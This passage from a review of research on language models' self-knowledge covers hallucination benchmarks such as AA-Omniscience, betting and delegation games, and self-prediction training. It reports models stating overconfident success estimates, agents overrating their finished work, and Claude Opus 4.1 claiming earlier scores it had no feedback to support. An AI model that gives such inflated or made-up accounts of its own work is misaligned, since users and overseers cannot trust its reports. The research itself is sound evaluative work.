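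P(IK) could measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than whether a particular model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this possibility with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different pretraining text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. When only the first model was right, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second's was 0.409. When only the second was right, the first's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. P(IK) therefore reflected some of what each particular model knew, but the differences were only five to seven percentage points. Much of the remaining information in P(IK) could be about how hard questions are for any model.

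These experiments tested monitoring but not control. The models reported probabilities to researchers but did not have to decide whether to answer, as a chatbot does.

### Scoring wrong answers against abstentions

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test of that decision, *AA-Omniscience*, for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. Models can't search for the answers and are instructed that it is better to admit they don't know than to be wrong. A separate model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

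If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the benchmark's main score is:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer costs as much as a right answer earns, and an abstention counts for nothing. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate. "Hallucination" is the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, and here the rate is the share of missed questions that the model answered wrongly:

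hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Suppose a cautious model and a bold model each face 1,000 questions and give no partial answers. The cautious model gets 400 right, gets 300 wrong and abstains on 300, so its hallucination rate is 300/600, or 50%. The bold model gets 600 right, gets 320 wrong and abstains on 80, so its rate is 320/400, or 80%. The bold model answers more questions correctly and has a higher net score, 28 against 10. But on the questions it doesn't get right, it is much more likely than the cautious model to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

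These numbers don't show that the cautious model has more self-knowledge. A model that would get 571 of the 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but skips 300 at random, would also end up with about 400 right, 300 wrong and 300 skipped. A low hallucination rate shows that a model abstains. To find out whether it abstains on questions it would have got wrong, someone would have to make it answer the ones it skipped.

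A model that refused every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models tested scored higher than that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

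Jackson and colleagues compared these results with the company's Intelligence Index, an average of ten other benchmarks of reasoning, coding, science and similar skills. They found that models with high index scores did not reliably have high net scores or low hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index and badly on AA-Omniscience, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the reverse. Their evidence is a scatter plot and examples like these, and they report no correlation coefficient.

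The results for size were similar. Among models with published parameter counts, larger ones got clearly more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. These models come from many developers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from differences in training.

### The scores of 2026 models

Net scores have risen a great deal since then. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon after the benchmark's launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the score mainly to the model's accuracy, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that its hallucination rate was 88%. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 by March 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 43 in August. In early September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44, one point ahead of Claude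 Fable 5.1.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The rest of each row below follows from the published figures. Those figures are rounded, so the calculated hallucination rates could be off by a few points.

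| Model | Date or version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Late 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 54% | 41% | 13 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 43 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
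| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

Developers' most capable models now have the best net scores, so net score is probably more strongly linked to general capability than it was in 2025. This is expected, because knowing more facts directly raises the net score. Hallucination rate still looks only weakly linked to general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model, but it answers wrongly on about 70% of those it misses. In April, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 17%. In September the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that can only have reached that rate by declining to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

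Even among the newest models, a lower rate is not always better. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on v1.1 is 4%, compared with Carbon's 11%. But Argon has few wrong answers and is still not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. It may be better than Carbon at spotting its mistakes, or it may just decline more often.

Repeating the 2025 comparison with the current Intelligence Index poses a further problem, because the index now includes AA-Omniscience. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of version 5.0 and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Some correlation is therefore guaranteed unless researchers remove those parts first.

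Capable models also differ widely on another benchmark. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions that models should not be able to answer. The questions are about invented people or things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, or details missing from a document in the prompt. Across 14 models, scores for handling these questions honestly ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, even though the models were nearly perfect at finding information that a document did contain.

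That near-perfect result rules out poor reading as the cause, but it is weak evidence about general capability, because a test that almost every model passes can't explain differences between them. The benchmark also has no ordinary questions that a model should answer, so a model that declined everything would get full marks for restraint. A confident right answer to an obscure question lowers the restraint score. More informatively, models that showed more restraint did not reliably have better-calibrated confidence in the answers they gave.

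### More knowledge or better awareness

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models answering factual questions without search tools have become more factual mostly by learning more facts. In their view, these models' awareness of the limits of their knowledge has improved much less and may be inherently hard to improve.

Even a well-calibrated model must be very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to avoid nearly all errors. One paper reviews studies that measure this ability by AUROC, and scores on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers, a loss the paper calls a "utility tax". The loss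 is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

They think developers are often unwilling to accept that loss, so they release models that answer anyway. As further evidence, they note that probes trained to detect truthfulness from a model's activations often fail on new kinds of data. Models can also learn to confess to deliberate misbehaviour without learning to confess to hallucinations. On SimpleQA Verified, another set of factual questions, most leading models rarely refuse and make many errors, while models that frequently refuse also withhold answers they would have got right. No model answers most of the questions while making few errors.

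This supports the view that discrimination is limited, but it does not show where past gains came from. Several of the AUROC figures are for older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the 52% comes from simulated data. A model may rarely refuse because it cannot spot its errors or because its developer trained it to answer regardless, and the SimpleQA Verified results would be the same in both cases.

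AA-Omniscience allows a rough test because it scores successive models on the same questions. The net score on the original questions rose by 38 points between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would have scored about 51 if the hallucination rate had stayed at 49%, but it scored 43 because the rate rose. The whole gain therefore came from greater knowledge, as Yona and colleagues would predict.

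Google's newer model, by contrast, seems to judge its own answers better than its predecessor. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two got almost the same share of questions right. If its hallucination rate had matched the older model's, it would have gained only about 2 points. The other 18 came from giving fewer wrong answers.

These abstentions probably weren't random either. Gemini 3 Pro gave a definite answer, right or wrong, to about 95% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 77%. If the newer model had the same knowledge and skipped questions at random, its accuracy would have dropped to around 44%, but it stayed at 55%. The newer model might have known much more and still skipped at random, but a simpler explanation is that it mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong. We don't know whether it was better than Gemini 3 Pro at recognising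 these questions, or whether Gemini 3 Pro recognised them too and answered anyway, so the improvement could be in monitoring or only in control.

About 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers are right. If answering every question would have matched Fable 5.1's 68%, then abstaining lost it about 13% of its right answers and prevented about 85% of its errors, a better tradeoff than the one Yona and colleagues describe. If it would have got 80% right, it lost about a quarter of its right answers by abstaining, and the tradeoff looks much closer to theirs. Their conjecture could still be correct, but their claim about where most gains came from does not hold for every developer.

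Yona and colleagues also propose avoiding the tradeoff by counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a model can give an uncertain answer as long as it marks the answer as uncertain. "I'm not sure" should then mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model can meet this standard without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it would still make confident errors.

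AA-Omniscience gives no credit for answers that hedge between candidates, even when one of them is correct. In an example from its grading instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. It answers that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must count the response as not attempted, so the model scores the same as one that only says it doesn't know.

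### How strong the evidence on size is

In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues report that studies generally find a "consistent association" between model size and metacognitive ability. They add that the evidence comes from only a few data points, that the models tested either have fewer than 9 billion parameters or are commercial models of undisclosed size, and that the tasks have little in common.

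Three works support the claim that larger and newer models judge their own answers better, but the limits of this evidence deserve at least as much weight as the claim. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a higher efficiency score than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the two models differ in many other ways. Another work tests whether models notice concepts that researchers add to their activations, a different kind of self-knowledge. The third, by Park and colleagues, also found clear differences between models of similar size from different families, which suggests that something other than size matters a good deal.

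Kadavath and colleagues' four models are better evidence for the association than any of this, because they go up to 52 billion parameters and differ little except in size. But the results are about calibration and discrimination, so we can't assume they hold for metacognitive efficiency. Most of the results also come from models without post-training, which almost no one uses as chatbots.

Larger models do not always judge their own answers better. The survey describes work by Sha and colleagues in which the smallest reasoning models in some families were better than larger ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the result may not apply to factual questions. Şenol and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters, trained to abstain when appropriate, sometimes did so better than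 models with 70 billion parameters that lacked this training. They also cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that larger models were not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Larger models may also make different kinds of mistakes from smaller ones. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 models of different sizes on a test that separates two kinds of hallucination. Each question asks for a short account of a person, place or work, including three specific facts. An account that doesn't fit the subject at all counts as a failure in breadth of knowledge, while one that fits but gets facts wrong counts as a failure in depth. A model earns one point for abstaining, or one point for each correct fact, up to three.

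The two failures may not be equally easy for a model to detect. A small model that has learned nothing about an obscure painter has a simple reason to decline a question about them. A larger model may have learned the painter's nationality and style but not the year of a particular exhibition, so it has to detect a small gap in a subject it otherwise covers well. Larger models could therefore improve at judging their answers and still make mistakes that are harder for them to detect.

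## Whether models can act on estimates of their own ability

Writing "90%" after an answer has no consequences for a model, and it may write 90% only because people often do. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, distrusts such self-reports, partly because models have learned to produce plausible, pleasing text. He instead studies how models act when self-knowledge would help them win.

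Psychologists have long worked this way with animals, which can't describe their doubts. In one common test, an animal faces memory or perception trials of varying difficulty and may decline any of them. If it mostly declines the trials it would have failed, it has some information about its chances, whatever the source. Other tests check whether an animal picks a tool or stores food for a need it doesn't have yet.

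Two studies from 2025 tested decisions of this kind in language models, and they seem to disagree about whether newer models judge their own ability better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models bet on their own success at programming tasks and found that newer and larger models were generally no better at judging themselves. Ackerman (2025) let models pass hard questions to a teammate and found that newer models judged themselves better.

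### Predicting success before writing a program

Barkan and colleagues' first experiment involved no decisions. They showed each model 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and told it not to solve them, but to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They warned it in the prompt that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate run, the model attempted every task.

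These percentages are in-advance confidence, since the model gives them before it has written a program. The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for models that can reason at length, so that they couldn't write the program in hidden steps first.

Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the share of tasks solved:

overconfidence = (1/N) × Σ p̂_i − (tasks solved / N)

Here p̂_i is the predicted chance of success on task i. Every model was overconfident. For most models, the predictions still separated solved tasks from unsolved ones better than chance (AUROC above 0.5).

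The researchers then ordered the models in the Llama, GPT and Claude families by their average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and professional knowledge. Among Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC appeared to rise. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the family was still catching up.

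Falling overconfidence is weak evidence of growing self-knowledge. If a model always predicts a 90% chance of success, its overconfidence falls from 50 points to 30 when it solves 60% of tasks instead of 40%. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence. The other two families' self-knowledge may also have improved even though their AUROC stayed flat, because a stronger model's remaining failures may be near misses, which are harder to distinguish from successes.

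### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model plays a contractor. It sees a programming task that pays $1 for a correct program and costs $1 for an incorrect one, states its estimated chance of success, and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the program and then learns whether it worked. The model gets nine offers in sequence and can see the full history of earlier ones each time.

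Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each of the nine contracts could be doable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and the researchers ran all of them with tasks drawn at random from the two groups. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that, so the researchers replaced any task from the first group that either model failed and any from the second that either solved.

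Half of the contracts are therefore doable for every model, which takes care of a problem with most comparisons between models. A stronger programmer has no advantage here, and any difference in profit comes from the choice of contracts. The average profit per contract is:

profit = ½ × (share of doable contracts accepted − share of impossible contracts accepted)

A perfect judge earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts everything, declines everything or flips a coin earns nothing.

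With this design, the experiment also cannot test the shared-difficulty hypothesis, because all the models could do some of the contracts and none of them could do the rest.

The models responded to experience quite differently. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat and its acceptance rate much more. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profit had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. All models still predicted success more than half the time, even though they could do only half the tasks.

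Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve with experience, while most models' rose a little and that of several smaller models fell. The extra profit came mainly from declining more often, which only works for a model that can already tell doable contracts from impossible ones to some degree. Take a model with an AUROC of about 0.76. If it accepts 99% of the doable contracts and 90% of the impossible ones, it makes 4.5 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 69% of the doable contracts and 31% of the impossible ones, it makes 19 cents per contract, and its AUROC can stay the same. Sonnet 3.5 seems to have had useful information from the first contract but to have acted on it only after some losses. In the terms Nelson and Narens used for people, its control improved without an improvement in its monitoring.

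More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The prompt also contributed to the results, because it included instructions to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

### Rational decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed from the percentages the models stated. For each level of winnings w, they looked for the threshold p_T(w) that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions. This suggests that the models chose sensibly given their stated percentages, and lost money because those percentages were too high.

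The thresholds also indicate how much each model appeared to care about losses. A decision-maker whose estimate sits exactly on its threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so that

p_T(w) × u(w+1) + (1 − p_T(w)) × u(w−1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts contracts only above 70%. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then u(−1) must be −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. By this measure all the models were risk-averse at every level of winnings, though most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

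This explains how a small drop in stated confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances, if many estimates were just above a high threshold. An earlier workshop abstract of the work, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead attributed the higher profits to models becoming more risk-averse.

Calling this result "rational" overstates it, however. The researchers also required that u(w) rise with winnings, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. A model that accepts 95% of its contracts will match a threshold of zero 95% of the time, whatever its percentages mean. Each model also gave its percentage and then its decision in the same reply, so the decision can be based on the percentage already written. The two may therefore agree even if nothing resembling confidence led to either.

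Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoid the last problem by collecting stated confidence in a separate run. In all the models they tested, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, even after they accounted for token probabilities, which were a better guide to whether an answer was right. The models' decisions thus seem to depend on some internal estimate that also shows up in their stated confidence, although that estimate is not very accurate.

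### Confidence during a long task

Users who give a model a large job would like it to notice early when the work is going badly. Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real software project. The model could run up to 70 commands. After each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two.

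The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first command for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

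The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and later fell below where it had started. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which helped distinguish the two. By the end, their confidence on the failed tasks had closed much of the gap. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on what they had submitted. The reasoning models did no better than the others on either measure, and some did worse.

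Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Some agents predicted success 77% of the time but achieved it 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the differences were not always significant. Finished work may look plausible to the model that produced it. That would fit their finding that calibration was best when they prompted the model to look for bugs.

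### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's first test resembles the opt-out trials that psychologists give to animals. A model reads a record of 50 earlier questions that shows its own answers and whether an imaginary teammate got each one right. It then answers each new question itself or leaves it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible between them. The model never has to state its confidence, but it can only do well by delegating the questions it would have got wrong.

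Ackerman had already identified those questions by testing each model on all of the questions. He used 447 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, and ran both sets as multiple choice and as short answer. He tested 17 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.

A model might delegate a question because it looks hard in general, and this could pass for self-knowledge. Ackerman therefore measured a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two things after removing what other variables explain. With one such variable z, the formula is:

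r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a model's decisions to delegate questions have a correlation of 0.40 with its having got them wrong beforehand, and both have a correlation of 0.50 with question length. The partial correlation, controlling for length, is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, so in this example half of the apparent self-knowledge was only a tendency to avoid long questions. Ackerman also controlled for subject, type of answer, human ratings of difficulty and the share of characters that aren't letters. For models whose token probabilities were available, he added the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right.

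Many models still had positive scores after these controls, but the highest was about 0.3. Ignoring the controls, a model that would get half the questions right and delegates half would score 0.3 if it delegated 65% of the questions it would miss and 35% of those it would get right. Few models had a significant score on all four sets of questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the pair to beat the better of the two alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

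The weakness may be partly due to the information the models had, rather than how they used it. Token probabilities from the earlier test separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so a model that followed its confidence perfectly would still have delegated some questions it could answer. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options. The best partial correlation with entropy was nearly 0.5. The models appear to use some signal related to their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice questions, since he calculated entropy only for those.

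That result could also arise without any process that monitors confidence. The delegate option competes with the answer options for probability, so "delegate" could win by default if no answer stands out. Ackerman checked this by having some of the successful models first decide whether to delegate, then see the question again before answering. The correlations with entropy shrank but generally remained.

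Surface signs of difficulty often affected decisions at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did. These signs were also unreliable, since almost 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the model was more likely to get right. For instance, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

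Ackerman also found some evidence to justify his distrust of self-reports. When he asked models how confident they were, their ratings usually followed surface difficulty more closely than their delegation decisions did, and followed entropy less closely. Their choices in a simpler game, where they could pass for no points or risk losing one, also depended more on how hard the questions looked. When the prompt left Claude Opus 4.1 free to explain its choices, it reported scores it had no feedback to support, claiming to have got 22% of the earlier questions right on one occasion and 64% on another.

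Wording can sway these decisions too. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports 18 experiments with open-weight models. Replacing confident language with doubtful language typically raised the share of problems that models delegated by about 21 percentage points. Whether a model switched its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could have solved that problem alone. The models' decisions already partly reflected their competence before the wording changed, and the new wording mostly added a separate effect.

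### A reluctance to delegate

Some models hardly delegate at all. GPT-5 was the most extreme, and a few models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two sets of questions in two formats, and found a significant bias towards answering in fifteen of the sixteen combinations. An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. Similar differences appeared in a version with no teammate, which suggests that the models weren't just misjudging their teammate.

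Such a habit can hide self-knowledge. Suppose a model would get half of all questions right and delegates only 5% of the total, all of which it would have missed. The correlation between delegating and being wrong is only 0.23, even though every delegation was justified. A model with the same knowledge but no reluctance to delegate could score close to 1. An AUROC calculated from graded confidence avoids this problem because it covers every threshold, but the Delegate Game records only one decision per question, so it covers only the threshold the model uses.

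Ackerman suspects that these habits come from post-training, because models from the same provider tend to share them. This is a reasonable guess, but he did not compare any model before and after post-training. If he is right, a developer could lower a model's score in this game by making it more inclined to help, without changing its self-knowledge.

### The Second Chance Game

Knowing that one will probably get a question right is different from knowing which answer one will give. People with a name on the tip of their tongue are often right that they know it, even though they can't recall it. Ackerman's other game tests whether models can predict their own answers.

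The model sees a question from the earlier test, learns that its answer was wrong and has to choose a different one. The catch is that the prompt doesn't show the old answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the old answer was lost in transmission. The score compares the two:

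score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 40% of its answers in the game and 10% in the neutral version scores 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, where 1 is a perfect score. Newer and larger models tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Models can raise this score without anticipating anything. They might pick at random, pick an option they consider implausible, or become more erratic. Random picks would be right no more often than chance on questions the model had originally missed, but every model with a raised score beat chance on those questions. A model picking implausible options would rarely choose its original second choice. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 chose it in 57% of its changed answers on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones, compared with the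 33% expected from picking evenly among the other three options. More erratic behaviour should raise entropy, and entropy did rise for Grok 3 and Qwen 3, among others. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

So OpenAI's models did best at anticipating their answers, but their reluctance to delegate held them back in the Delegate Game. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. The interim report calls it "curiously deficient" compared with GPT-4o in the Delegate Game, yet finds that it showed the strongest evidence of anticipating its own answers. In slides for the later version of the work, Ackerman (2026) describes assessing confidence and anticipating an answer as separate skills.

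The different rankings point that way, but different habits could also produce them. A model that tends to avoid delegating will do badly in one game, and one that tends to avoid contradicting itself will do badly in the other, regardless of what it knows. Grok 3's results show that a model's performance can fail to reflect its knowledge. On short-answer questions, it sometimes delegated and then volunteered the answer it would have given, which on the factual questions often matched its original answer. Yet it did not raise its change rate on those same questions in the Second Chance Game.

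The successful models also may not anticipate their answers in the way a person would. Someone who can foresee their answer should find it easiest to avoid when they are sure of it, but the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. A model could also succeed to some extent by avoiding the answer that any similar model would give, and the game includes no comparison with other models that would reveal this.

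### Why the studies seem to disagree about progress

The scores Ackerman reports for the Delegate Game improve significantly from older to newer models on three of the four sets of questions. He describes this as a trend towards more recent models, but his charts order them roughly by overall capability, so the result can't separate release date from capability. The result also combines models from six developers, so the improvement could come partly from which developers happen to have models near the top. Barkan and colleagues looked for trends within each developer's models, but with fewer models in each group, a trend is harder to see.

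The studies also tested different judgements. Picking the right option out of four depends mainly on whether the model has the relevant knowledge, while writing a program that passes every test depends on many small steps it hasn't taken yet. Models could plausibly have improved at predicting their success on the first task but not the second.

The two studies' measures could also produce opposite trends from the same models. Unlike Ackerman, Barkan and colleagues did not remove surface signs of difficulty. If older models got a respectable AUROC just by recognising hard-looking tasks, newer models could have more information about themselves without much improvement in AUROC. Neither study applied both analyses to the same data, so this remains a guess.

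Neither study found that the most capable models were reliably the best judges of themselves. Anthropic's Opus models are larger than its Sonnet models, but Opus 4 ranked behind every Sonnet model in the contract experiment, and Opus 4.1 was unimpressive in the Delegate Game. Both studies tested only models released by 2025, which are several generations behind the current ones. The 2026 studies by Kumaran and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues confirm that models act on some estimate of confidence and that agents overrate themselves, but they do not repeat the comparison across generations.

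Even a repeat would have to account for the fact that winning a game takes more than self-knowledge. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) describes a game in which a model has to act on what it and others know. When the researchers told the models who knew what, capable models improved. Six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement, although they answered a basic comprehension question almost perfectly, so they had the information but could not use it to choose the right move. A weak model might likewise fail the Delegate Game even if it could tell how uncertain it was. A stronger successor would then appear to have gained self-knowledge when it had only become better at playing.

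## Whether a model knows more about itself than another model does

According to the shared-difficulty hypothesis, a model's confidence reflects only which questions are hard for language models in general. An experimenter can test this by asking an outside observer, usually a second model, to predict how likely the first model is to answer correctly. If the observer predicts this as well as the first model does, the first model's own predictions may require only general knowledge.

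Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions, half of which look easy and half of which look hard. Both assign 80% confidence to every answer on the easy-looking questions and 20% to every answer on the hard-looking ones, and neither uses any information about itself.

| Questions | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy-looking | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
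| 100 hard-looking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

Each model gets 80 of the easy-looking questions right and 20 of the hard-looking ones, so both are perfectly calibrated. Each also has an AUROC of 0.80 (0.64 from correctly ordered pairs plus half of the 0.32 from ties). But A's confidence predicts B's results equally well. On the 40 questions that only one model gets right, A's AUROC is 0.5, because its right answers and its wrong answers are each split evenly between easy-looking and hard-looking questions.

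A researcher who tested only model A might credit it with self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, uses "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that a model can know more about itself than an observer can, by drawing on internal information that the observer can't reliably recover from its behaviour. For a fair test, the observer needs the same evidence about A's past behaviour that A has.

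### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, gave the observer that evidence. They asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. One prompt asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model had to predict the second character of the answer it would give. If it answered "Togo" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction was "o". Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any steps.

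The researchers fine-tuned each model by training it further on a narrow set of 30,000 such questions, each with the correct prediction, taken from the model's own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model, and tested both on six datasets that neither had trained on.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task. More training data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

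Two further experiments support the same conclusion. The training examples included only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models also learned something about how often they would give other answers. On a task about sequences of animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it was trained on itself. The gap was 21.3 points for a model trained to predict another model. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

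These abilities were narrow, though. Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-3.5 outperformed its observer by only 0.8 percentage points. Trained models still couldn't predict facts about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also failed to detect biases in their own answers and didn't improve consistently on tests of self-knowledge that were less like their training tasks, including one that required copies of a model to coordinate with each other.

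### Whether the model just does the task

Asking a model for the second letter of the answer it would give is close to asking it for the second letter of the next country in a list. A trained model could ignore the reference to itself, work out the country as usual and pick out the letter. It would then have learned to answer a two-step question rather than to examine itself.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, with its earlier layers producing the answer and its later layers extracting the property. They argue that this still counts as introspection, because the model gains a true fact about itself that the observer could not work out from thousands of examples, and their definition requires no more than that. The poor results before training also suggest that models don't, by default, treat a question about their answer as the same as the original question.

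*Can LLMs Introspect?* agrees that self-simulation satisfies the condition of privileged access. The paper adds a second condition, that the model must represent something about its own states, for example that it guessed an answer. Self-simulation doesn't require this.

The objection matters more than the reply for whether self-knowledge is separate from reasoning. If a model predicts its own output by doing the task, its self-knowledge has no mechanism of its own. It should also fail to predict outputs that are too long to compute before replying, which fits the story example. GPT-3.5's tiny advantage could then be due to weakness at two-step questions rather than less access to itself.

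The advantage may also be specific to certain tasks. In a similar experiment, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Each model trained on claims about itself and on claims about the other. Both improved, but each judged claims about itself only as well as the other model did. These models are much smaller than Llama 70B, so either their size or the task could explain the different result.

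### Controlling for similarity

A model might predict itself best because of similarity rather than introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that models are better at predicting models similar to them. A model is always most similar to itself, so it could predict itself better than a dissimilar observer could, even without introspecting. A better test compares the model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model.

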